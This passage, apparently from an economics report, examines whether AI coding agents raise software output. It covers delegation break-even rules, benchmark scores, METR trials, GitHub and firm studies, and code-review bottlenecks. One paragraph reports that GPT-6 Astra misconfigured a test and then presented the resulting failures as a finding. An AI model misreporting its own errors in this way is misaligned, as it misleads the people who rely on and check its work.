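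Firms may gain more by handing neighbouring stages to AI together than one at a time. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model firms that let AI carry out unbroken chains of steps, and in their model steady improvements in AI quality produce uneven gains in productivity. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that a firm may have to automate several tasks at once for automating any of them to be worthwhile. A modest early return on a coding agent is therefore weak evidence of the value of an agent that codes, tests and reviews.

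Economic history supports part of this objection. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that the US would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. Most of the gain came from extending machines to more tasks, because the tasks not yet automated soon limit what better machines can add. The estimate is rough, since they used an AI research tool to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when. They also project that growth will accelerate slowly, because a few tasks that only people can do are enough to hold back overall growth.

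Most firms still use human reviewers. For them, the limit that the human stages place on the gain is a reasonable guide to the coming year's budget, though a poor forecast for the next five years.

### Weak points in the model

Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised and treat the 0.25 as suggestive. They fit two numbers to five measured gains from one early tool, using developers' public work on GitHub. They also assume that every stage has the same weight and elasticity, although deciding whether to release a product has little in common with bundling edited files into a commit.

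The low elasticity is also due in large part to one large drop, from a 228% gain in lines to a 51% gain in files. If some of the extra lines were padding, the model would wrongly attribute part of that drop to a human bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues think padding is unlikely with autocomplete because developers accept or reject each suggestion, but developers can accept long-winded code too.

The model's assumption that more code can never reduce output probably also makes it too optimistic. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes the quality of the code as well as the amount, so it can create a bottleneck at review. If agents' code needs more correction, it takes up human effort that was already scarce. In the worked example, doubling the code raised output by 21%. If correcting that code also takes up a fifth of the human effort, H falls to 0.8, and output ends about 1% lower than before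 the firm bought the agents.

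## The case for deciding task by task

If correcting agents' code can cancel the gain from writing it faster, a firm needs to know which changes will need correcting. People who hold the third position think no single answer suits a whole firm, because the same agent can save hundreds of dollars on one change and lose money on the next. For each task, they compare the cost of having a person do it with the full cost of giving it to an agent.

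### The break-even rule

Suppose a developer could make a change at a cost of h. If the firm delegates the change, it pays t for the AI and r for the time someone spends specifying the task and checking the result. The result is acceptable with probability p. Otherwise a person does the task from scratch, at the full cost h. Two further costs arrive after release: E, the extra loss to expect from escaped defects, and M, the extra upkeep. On average, delegation costs

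t + r + (1 − p) × h + E + M

This is less than h when

p × h > t + r + E + M

The left side is the human work that the firm avoids on average, and the right side is what it pays to avoid it.

Suppose the tax-number field would take $800 of a developer's time. The agent costs $20, specifying and checking cost $150, the result is acceptable 70% of the time, and there is no extra upkeep. On average, the firm avoids $560 of work and pays $170, so it gains $390 before allowing for defects. With these costs, the gain would disappear if p fell to just over 21%.

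Suppose the field belongs to an internal tool, where a fault costs the accounts department $500 of lost time. Even if delegation made a fault ten percentage points more likely, E would be only $50, and the firm would still gain $340. The code could be identical in a system that handles customers' payments, but a failure there might cost $5 million once the firm has paid its customers' claims. If delegation raises the chance of such a failure by 1 in 10,000, E is $500, and the firm loses $110 on average each time it delegates.

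No firm can measure a difference that small from its own record. Even after 30,000 delegated changes without a serious failure, a firm could be only 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. It therefore has to estimate E for the payment system by judgment. E can be negative if agents leave fewer serious faults than people do.

For smaller tasks, the cost of checking can determine whether delegation saves money. If a developer's time on the task would cost $250 and the other figures stay the same, the firm avoids $175 and pays $170, a gain of $5. If a reviewer who costs $100 an hour needs six more minutes, the firm loses $5 instead. A firm with 2,000 such tasks a year would do best to delegate all of them in the first case and none if each needs the extra review time.

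A firm can also spend money to improve r and p. A $30,000 test suite that cuts r from $150 to $50 pays for itself after 300 tasks. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, which merges hundreds of changes a month, would recover the cost quickly, while a firm with 40 suitable tasks a year would need seven and a half years. The right choice can therefore differ between two firms with the same task and the same agent.

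After a failed attempt, the firm can also let the agent try again. If checking accounted for $100 of the $150, a second attempt costs $120, so it is worth making if its chance of success is above 15%. That chance is usually lower than the first time, because tasks that the agent has already failed are more likely to be hard or to have poor instructions.

### When the check misses errors

The rule in its simplest form treats checking as a fixed cost. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, treat it as a choice. In their mathematical model, a worker decides how often to delegate and how much effort to put into checking. More effort catches more of the AI's errors, but each extra hour catches fewer than the last. If the check catches a share c of the errors, the average cost of delegating a task is

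t + r + (1 − p) × c × h

When c is 1, the check catches every bad result, and comparing this cost with h gives the core of the break-even rule, p × h > t + r. When c is lower, some bad results get through. With p at 0.7 and c at 0.9, a person redoes 27 of every 100 tasks and three go out faulty. The firm appears to save $24 a task because people redo less work, but the three faulty results come back as escaped defects.

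The payment system would need a far better check. If 30% of the agent's results are bad, the check can miss only one bad result in 3,000 to hold the extra risk to 1 in 10,000. This assumes that every missed error causes the $5 million failure and that a developer working alone would never cause one. Both assumptions are too harsh, since most bugs in a payment system don't cost millions, but even under much milder assumptions, a tired reviewer would find it hard to catch enough errors.

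The model also explains why behaviour can change abruptly. For a given level of checking, the worker's net benefit rises or falls in proportion to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate always or never. A slight change in the AI's reliability or the worker's skill can turn a small gain from delegating into a small loss, or the reverse, and so move all the work between the AI and the worker. The switch becomes gradual if delegation has a separate drawback that grows more steeply as the share delegated rises.

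Workers in the model follow one of three patterns. People who do the task efficiently but check poorly keep doing it by hand. Those who are slow at the task and poor at checking delegate it and don't check the result. People who check well delegate the task and check the result.

At the switching point, a worker loses nothing by changing, because the two options are equally good. The damage arises because the worker and the employer have different stakes. An engineer who delegates the payment change saves most of a day, while the firm would bear nearly all the loss from a $5 million failure. Delegating with only a quick check can therefore make sense for the engineer but not for the firm, even if the engineer judges the odds perfectly.

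Somebody who gets a little better at checking may therefore start to delegate before they check well enough, which lowers the quality of their work. A more capable AI can also lower the quality of work from people who check badly, because it makes delegation more tempting. Time pressure makes this worse, since a worker with too few hours can neither do the task by hand nor check the AI's work thoroughly. One remedy is for employers to reward the checking itself, where they can observe it.

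There is little evidence for the model. Huang and colleagues fit it to real data from one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician alone got 17 of 38 cases completely right, the AI alone got 14, and the clinician using the AI got 15 while spending about a third less time on each case. Huang and colleagues calculate that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. A difference of two cases proves little, and they present the example as an illustration of the method.

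### How often an agent's work is acceptable

No published figure gives p for a firm's own tasks, but several tests come close. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own repositories and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent gets an informal request and has to infer much of what the maintainer would want. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place, a thorough agent also fixes the same bug elsewhere.

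Solutions that fail any blocking requirement score zero, and the others earn marks against a weighted list of criteria. When Cognition launched the test in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

These scores are not direct estimates of p, because a solution can clear every blocking requirement and still lose marks on the rest. The share of solutions that clear all the blocking requirements is therefore at least as high as the score, which means at least 49% for Fable 5.2. If clearing them makes a change acceptable, the gain on the $800 task in the example is still at least $222. An agent that fails half the time can be worth using, provided someone reliably notices the failures.

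The tasks are also harder than most of a firm's work. *FrontierCode 1.1*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the previous version as a test of real, hard open-source issues. Much of a firm's work is smaller, and a colleague can answer the agent's questions. The grading is also strict. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the test's rate of accepting bad solutions is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test. But a private system with ten years of undocumented changes may be harder for an agent than a well-kept public project.

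Results on the two versions suggest how much p depends on the task. The model solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in 1.1, and the grading is stricter. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on 2.0, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. A firm that estimated p on small changes and applied the estimate to large ones could be badly wrong.

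Developers' work isn't perfect by this standard either. In 80% of the tasks, the final model solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and one audit of those accepted changes found a security hole. A fair comparison has to hold developers and the agent to the same standard.

The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to p, because it counts how often an agent's finished project is at least as good as a professional's. The projects are freelance jobs that clients paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test and reported 2.5% for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The projects span many fields, including animation and architecture, so the index is better evidence of the pace of improvement than of how well an agent would handle one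 firm's pull requests.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. Neither figure captures the value that a partly correct result can have. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

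If acceptable means usable without changes, p on those tasks was about zero. But suppose a person can repair a flawed result for half the cost of doing the task. In the $800 example, the firm then pays $20 + $150 + $400, or $570, and still saves $230. An agent that never delivers finished work can therefore be worth using if its mistakes are easy to find and fix. Some mistakes are hard to find. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models, and a reviewer would have to check the set-up to notice the error.

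Records of everyday use show a similar spread. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites SWE-chat, a Stanford collection of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote ended up in commits. That figure understates p, because developers also throw away code from experiments. The split between sessions is more informative. Agents wrote virtually all of the committed code in 41% of sessions, and people wrote all of it in 23%. An average would hide this difference between work that agents can finish and work that developers end up doing.

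### How experienced developers sort their work

Developers were already sorting tasks this way without a formula. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025; a different Huang) observed 13 developers at work and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025, all with at least three years of professional experience. "Vibing" in the title means trusting the agent's code without reading it carefully. The table shows how many survey responses called each kind of task suitable or unsuitable for agents, and which term in the break-even rule probably explains the answers.

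| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or simple | 33 | 1 | High p, low r |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 | High p |
| Tedious or repetitive | 26 | 0 | High h for the skill required |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 | Low E |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 | Low r |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 | p varies |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 | High r |
| Fitting into existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 | Low p, high r |
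| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 | Low p |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 | Low p, high r |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive | 0 | 8 | High E |

The tax-number change includes tasks from more than one of these categories. Most developers in the survey would have an agent add the database column and the box on the page. They would decide for themselves whether the number should be compulsory, because that is business logic. Twelve respondents said agents were unsuitable for replacing human decisions, and none said they were suitable.

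A task's size matters less than the label "complex" suggests. One of the observed developers used agents to move a program to React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, and finished in three days instead of the estimated two weeks. The developer didn't think the team had caught any bugs since. Such a move is a lot of work, but the old program shows what the new one should do, so the new one is easy to specify and check.

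The observed developers also differed in how closely they checked the agent's work. Nine worked on tasks within their expertise and reviewed every change the agent made. Three worked outside their expertise and let the agent lead. They watched its decisions and tested the results but didn't necessarily read its code. This resembles the patterns in the delegation model, where how a person delegates depends on their skill at checking, although the evidence from so few sessions is only suggestive.

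The respondents were active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% of those invited answered, so they were probably keener on agents than most developers. That makes their reluctance to delegate decisions more notable. But the survey collected opinions and did not measure what the tasks cost, and respondents were judging the agents of autumn 2025. The broad pattern held a year later, when Epoch found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

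### Rising success rates and the cost of sorting

Supporters of wide delegation reply that any list of suitable tasks soon goes out of date. An agent that fails at legacy code today may manage it six months later. The Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Epoch has dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

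They also object that sorting takes engineers' attention, which they regard as the scarcest resource. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends ten minutes deciding on each task, sorting 100 tasks costs about $1,670. Suppose 95 of them would pass anyway and the other five are payment changes that would lose $110 each if delegated. Sorting then avoids only $550 of losses, so the firm would do better to delegate everything.

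A firm that judges each task alone can also miss a gain from delegating several together. Delegating three linked tasks that would each take $200 of a developer's time loses $30 per task at the usual p of 0.7, because each needs its own $150 of specifying and checking. If one set of instructions and one check can cover all three for $200, the total cost is $260. Delegation then saves money if the whole chain comes out right more than about 43% of the time.

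The objection about attention is weaker when failure is expensive. If delegation raises the chance of the payment failure by 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, each of those five changes loses $4,610, and sorting is well worth the cost. Since a firm can't tell which figure is right, it makes sense to sort the code base once instead of sorting every task. Engineers can list the few parts where a failure would be ruinous, require a person to check every change there, and let agents work more freely elsewhere. The list takes an afternoon to write and adds almost no cost per task. Bhati recommends a similar approach, with stricter checks for riskier changes.

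Higher success rates could eventually shorten even that list. If p rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and the check stays as good, bad results fall from 30 in 100 to five, and E for the payment change falls from $500 to about $83. Delegating it then gains about $507. But checking is unlikely to stay as good, because it will seem less worthwhile. At $100 a check, finding one bad result costs about $333 when 30% are bad and $2,000 when 5% are. Engineers who rarely find anything will start to skim, so the firm has to keep insisting on careful checks of payment code even when they rarely find a problem.

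## Whether faster coding leads to more shipped software

Supporters of wide delegation expect most of the extra code to reach customers, while the weak-link model predicts that only a little of it will. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some ran randomised trials, in which chance decides who may use AI or on which tasks, so any later difference is probably due to the AI. Others compared the records of developers and firms before and after they adopted it. The trials isolate the effect of AI better, but they measure only finished tasks or pull requests, and only the records cover releases and completed projects.

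### Trials from the autocomplete years

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials between September 2022 and December 2023 to decide how widely to adopt GitHub Copilot's autocomplete. Each company gave randomly chosen developers or teams access first and made the others wait. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week.

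The estimate has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. In most weeks a typical developer completed no pull requests, which makes the counts erratic. Many developers also ignored the offer of access. At Microsoft only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%. By April the developers without access were asking for it, so Microsoft ended the trial early and gave them access.

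Because so many people ignored the offer, a plain comparison of the two groups would have understated Copilot's effect. Cui and colleagues in effect divided the groups' difference in output by their difference in use. If the offer raised a group's output by 8% and the share of people using Copilot by 40 percentage points, the gain among users would be 20%. The division magnifies any noise in the comparison. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* adds that results varied across the three companies. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it.

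In a trial in the summer of 2024, Google gave 96 of its engineers the same complex task. Those with three AI features finished in about 21% less time, though the estimate had a wide margin of error (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*). The researchers chose the task, so the trial measured speed on one assignment and could not show whether Google released more software.

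### METR's trial of early 2025

METR ran the first trial of this kind on agents in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any corrections that reviewers asked for.

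The developers had fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip, so nobody could improve the result by splitting one job into several pull requests. The trial also measured work that the projects wanted, done to the standard their reviewers required.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

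Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, several of them specific to the setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The trial is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Its finding that developers overestimated their speedup by 39 percentage points is more durable, and is a reason to distrust engineers' estimates of their own gains.

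### Why the second METR trial failed

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

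METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part because the study would have randomly barred them from using AI on about half their work. Others took part but withheld some tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they did this, and one explained that a task AI could finish in two hours might take 20 by hand, which was too painful to risk.

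Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five take two hours each with or without AI. The other five take four hours each by hand and one hour each with an agent. AI cuts the total from 30 hours to 15. If the developer submits only the first five tasks to METR's trial, the results will show no saving, however carefully METR analyses the data.

Other problems came from how people work with agents. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done by hand. Several found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks made developers less willing to work by hand.

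METR's conclusion that its estimates are probably a lower bound is convincing, but the size of the bias is unknown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The overall estimate rises to about 20% if half the tasks and developers are assumed to be missing and to resemble the high end of the data. But if developers withheld tasks that would take around 20 hours by hand, the missing gains could be far larger than any in the sample.

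### Speed and value

METR has since turned to other methods while it redesigns the trial. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and ones that assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates, from the logs of seven METR technical staff, that Claude Code made the tasks they used it for between 1.5 and 13 times as fast in January 2026. The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper bound and puts the true productivity gain much lower.

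The reason is that people choose different tasks once an agent makes some of them much faster, as METR explains in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026). Suppose an agent builds an internal dashboard in one hour that would have taken a developer ten, a tenfold speedup. If the dashboard was worth only two hours of the team's time, nobody would have built it by hand, and the developer has produced two hours' worth of value in an hour. A study that estimates how long the finished work would have taken without AI will still report the tenfold figure. Epoch AI used language models to make this kind of estimate for engineers' work on OpenAI's Codex, and likewise describes its result as an upper bound on the time saved.

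METR (2026) also asked about both speed and value in a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3 times a year earlier and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

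Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be keener on AI than the rest. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked into seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. In the two cases where it could see the work, it was confident that they had overstated the gain.

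None of these methods tracks a code change all the way to the customer. To do that, researchers have had to rely on records of developers' work instead of randomised experiments.

### From commits to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues identified adopters among more than 100,000 GitHub developers by the traces each tool leaves, such as a Copilot subscription from 2022, an instruction file for Claude Code, or a pull request that an agent opened. They matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier.

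The study then used a form of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in a group that did not. Here, the comparison group's period is one year earlier, because by 2025 developers who showed no sign of using AI might have been using it privately, which would have hidden part of the effect. The drawback is that anything else that changed on GitHub between the two years could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

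Between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, weekly commits were 36% higher with autocomplete. Agents beside a developer raised commits by 109%, and agents working alone added another 34%. The headline figure of 180% is roughly the sum of the three. The headline 30% gain in releases is also a sum, of 10% from autocomplete and 20% from agents beside a developer. The people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 were largely not the ones who adopted agents in 2025. A firm whose developers already have autocomplete should therefore expect adding agents to raise releases by closer to 20%.

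The evidence on releases is also more limited than the evidence on commits. The calculation needs each developer's earlier release rate, so it leaves out anyone who published no releases in the weeks before adoption. The commit analysis covers about 17,300 Claude Code adopters, but the release analysis covers only 2,800 of them. The gain in releases was 29% for that group, but close to zero for people who adopted Codex or GitHub's agent for working beside a developer. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code was the better tool or attracted more skilled developers.

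People tend to adopt a tool when they are about to start a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis on two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, was associated with a lasting rise of about 23%. Docker may have caused part of that rise, so 23% is a reasonable upper limit on the error, and most of the 109% rise for AI remains. The much smaller gain in releases is less certain, although the two products also had smaller effects than AI on releases.

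The percentages are also averages across developers, so they can overstate the increase in a team's total output. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the two together produce only 11% more. Agents working beside a developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so a firm that employs full-time engineers should expect a gain closer to 62%.

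Demirer and colleagues check their autocomplete result against the trials at Microsoft, Accenture and the manufacturer, and find the two consistent. But the estimates for each stage differ considerably. The trials found 26% more pull requests and 14% more commits, while the GitHub records show 11% more pull requests and 36% more commits. Because the trials have wide margins of error, the agreement offers only modest support for the method.

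### New apps without new users

Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four software marketplaces up to May 2026 and found that releases rose in three of them. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before coding agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. Monthly releases on Google's app store recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 after a long decline. Releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, changed little.

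In the three stores where usage could be measured, the apps launched in a given month attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier groups had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the new apps did not give even a few people something better suited to them, because more apps could have found users even as the typical newcomer did worse. At 50,000 new apps a month, a failure rate of 79% leaves 10,500 that find a small audience. At 100,000 a month, a failure rate of 86% leaves 14,000. People who switched to a better app would not necessarily have raised total use.

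The flat total has two possible causes. The extra apps may be poor because their developers skipped testing and polishing. Or they may be good but go unnoticed, since people have limited attention and the stores can promote only so many apps. The second problem affects some firms far more than others. A start-up launching a consumer app has to compete for attention, while the company adding a tax-number field already has its customers, and the accounts department will use the field on the day it appears. The study does not cover this kind of business and internal software.

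### Inside 718 companies

Chen and Stratton come closer to an employer's position. Their data, from Jellyfish's customers, cover about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and Jira records. In Jira, a widely used issue tracker, teams mark an issue as resolved once the work is in use and group issues into "epics", each representing a whole project or feature. Chen and Stratton could therefore follow a single company's work from the first line of code to the finished feature.

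Chen and Stratton also use difference-in-differences, but with firms instead of developers. They compare firms that had adopted an AI tool with firms that had not yet adopted one or never did. The comparison is fair if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the tool. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some than at others. A slow legal department probably has little to do with how fast a product is growing, though firms that adopt early may be better managed in other ways.

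The table sets their results beside those from GitHub.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete (Demirer and colleagues) | Agents beside a developer (Demirer and colleagues) | AI assistants (Chen and Stratton) | AI agents (Chen and Stratton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 12%, not significant | 30% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 5%, not significant | 23% |
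| Finished work | 10% (releases) | 20% (releases) | Not significant (issues and epics) | Not significant, at most 12% (issues and epics) |

Agents raised every measure of coding, but the rise in finished issues and epics was too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out an increase above 12%, and the most likely gain is smaller. Chen and Stratton also checked whether teams were finishing larger issues rather than more of them, which a count would miss. They trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

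The loss appears to happen at code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision before merging. The table fits this explanation, since most of the gain in lines is still present at the pull request stage but largely disappears afterward. The extra comments suggest that reviewers had more to correct as well as more to read.

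When Jellyfish announced the study's preliminary results, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it reported that code quality did not seem to be suffering. The August 2026 version, with more firms and later data, found the heavier corrections. Under the research agreement, Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

### Fewer engineers or the same number

Unchanged output could also mean that firms used the faster coding to manage with fewer people. Chen and Stratton find no significant change in employment after firms adopted either kind of tool. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a company's total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in its engineers. This excludes mass replacement but not a moderate cut, such as a firm with 200 engineers losing 27 of them.

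Crane and Soto (2026) found in *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve study, that growth in the employment of coders in the United States has slowed sharply since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The slowdown remained after they accounted for how well the industries that employ coders were doing.

The two findings are compatible because Chen and Stratton measure how adopters differ from firms that have yet to adopt. If every software company hires fewer people because it expects AI to do more of the work, adopters and non-adopters slow down together, and the comparison shows no difference. The slowdown also began more than two years before agents came into wide use, so agents can't have started it.

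### Why the estimates differ

Pull requests rose 65% among individuals on GitHub who chose to use an agent and 23% across everyone at companies that bought one. These figures don't contradict each other because they cover different groups. In an earlier analysis that Jellyfish published, Chen and Stratton treated a firm as an adopter from the day it began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor, so their result from that date includes even engineers who never open the tool.

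Suppose 35% of a firm's engineers use agents and each opens 65% more pull requests, while the others carry on as before. The firm's total then rises by 23%, as Chen and Stratton found. If the same engineers produce 20% more finished work, the firm's total rises by 7%, well within the 12% limit. The 35% is an assumption chosen to match the 23%, and the two studies count finished work differently. Still, low take-up alone could account for most of the gap. The 12% limit therefore applies to firms as they were using agents up to March 2026, and a firm whose engineers all use them well could exceed it.

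The kind of project also matters, and Demirer and colleagues could see only public code. Many public projects have one or two developers, who can publish a release whenever they like. A company's developer may have to wait for a reviewer, a security check and a date on the release calendar, as the engineer at Itaú did. Demirer and colleagues used GitHub's internal records for November 2025 to check how much they were missing. Their method had found only 24% of the people using agents that work alone, but it captured 73% of the agent activity of the people it found. They take this as a sign that their sample is representative, but the 73% covers only the users they found. The other 76% probably include many people who work only on private company code.

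Counts of merged pull requests, releases and epics can all miss a real gain in output, and the count of merged pull requests can also exaggerate one. A merged pull request may go unused for weeks behind a setting that keeps the new feature switched off. A release may contain one small repair or six months of work, so a team that ships twice as much in each release would show no increase in the count. An epic takes long enough that one begun with agents in January 2026 might not have been complete when the data ended in March.

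Researchers have not settled on a common measure of productivity. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants since 2023 and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, with a typical study using five. They judged the studies too different from one another to pool their results statistically. Positive effects were more common where researchers asked developers for their impressions, and neutral or negative effects were more common where they took objective measurements or ran statistical tests. METR's first trial found the same gap between impressions and measurements in a single group of 16 people.

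A firm can avoid some of these problems in its own records by choosing the measure before it adopts an agent. Counting the issues resolved each month, for a year before and a year after adoption, would be more informative than counting pull requests, as long as the team doesn't start splitting its issues into smaller ones. Comparing teams that adopt early with teams that adopt late would help separate the agent's effect from that of a busy season.

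### What newer models may have changed

The technology has changed since both large studies collected their data. Demirer and colleagues' code records and Chen and Stratton's both end in March 2026, before agents' share of GitHub pull requests more than doubled. All the adopters in Demirer and colleagues' study had started by December 2025.

The clearest sign that better models increase the gain in commits comes from developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their gain declined and levelled off while the tool ran on Anthropic's Opus 4 and 4.1 models, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 replaced them in November 2025. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose underlying model didn't change during the period, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues therefore credit the later gains to better models more than to practice. They also cite a study of the Cursor editor,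 whose users sent agents 44% more messages per week after Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out, with the increase concentrated in more complex tasks.

However, commits are an early stage of the process, and a better model could help or hinder the later ones. If its code needs fewer corrections, each review takes less time and more work gets through. But the review queue may still grow if developers submit twice as many changes. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer and colleagues expect the first effect to outweigh the second eventually. Chen and Stratton's data include only about four months of work after Opus 4.5, which is too short to show whether this has begun.

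Bennett (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day randomised trial in August at a company's sites in India, and it is now under way. Participants add features to a document-management application in two sessions of three and a half hours, with seven tasks in each. The AI models used in the trial also attempt every task without human help, so the results should show how much a developer still adds. The trial ends before anyone has to release the software, so it can't measure how many of the features would have reached a customer.

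## Who checks the code, and what checking costs

In the records of 718 firms, the extra code that agents wrote reached the pull-request stage and then slowed at code review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) adds governance and training newcomers to the purposes of review that Monperrus discusses, such as finding defects and spreading knowledge. A colleague who reviews the tax-number change learns that the customer form now holds tax numbers, and takes some responsibility for the change by approving it.

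### Why reading can take longer than writing

A reviewer has to work out from the finished code what a function is for and which alternatives failed, which a developer who wrote it by hand would already know. Suppose an agent writes the 200 lines of the tax-number change in ten minutes. The changed lines don't include the export that sends customer data to a marketing firm, so the reviewer will find that it leaks tax numbers only by searching for other code that reads the new column. If that search takes an hour, checking takes six times as long as writing did, and the search would take the same hour if the code had taken two days to write.

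Code authors also spend time on review. Bhati cites Google's figure that authors do about 60 minutes of active work on an average change between sending it for review and submitting it.

Many reviewers don't fully understand the code they approve. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for its *AI Code Review Report 2026*. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system.

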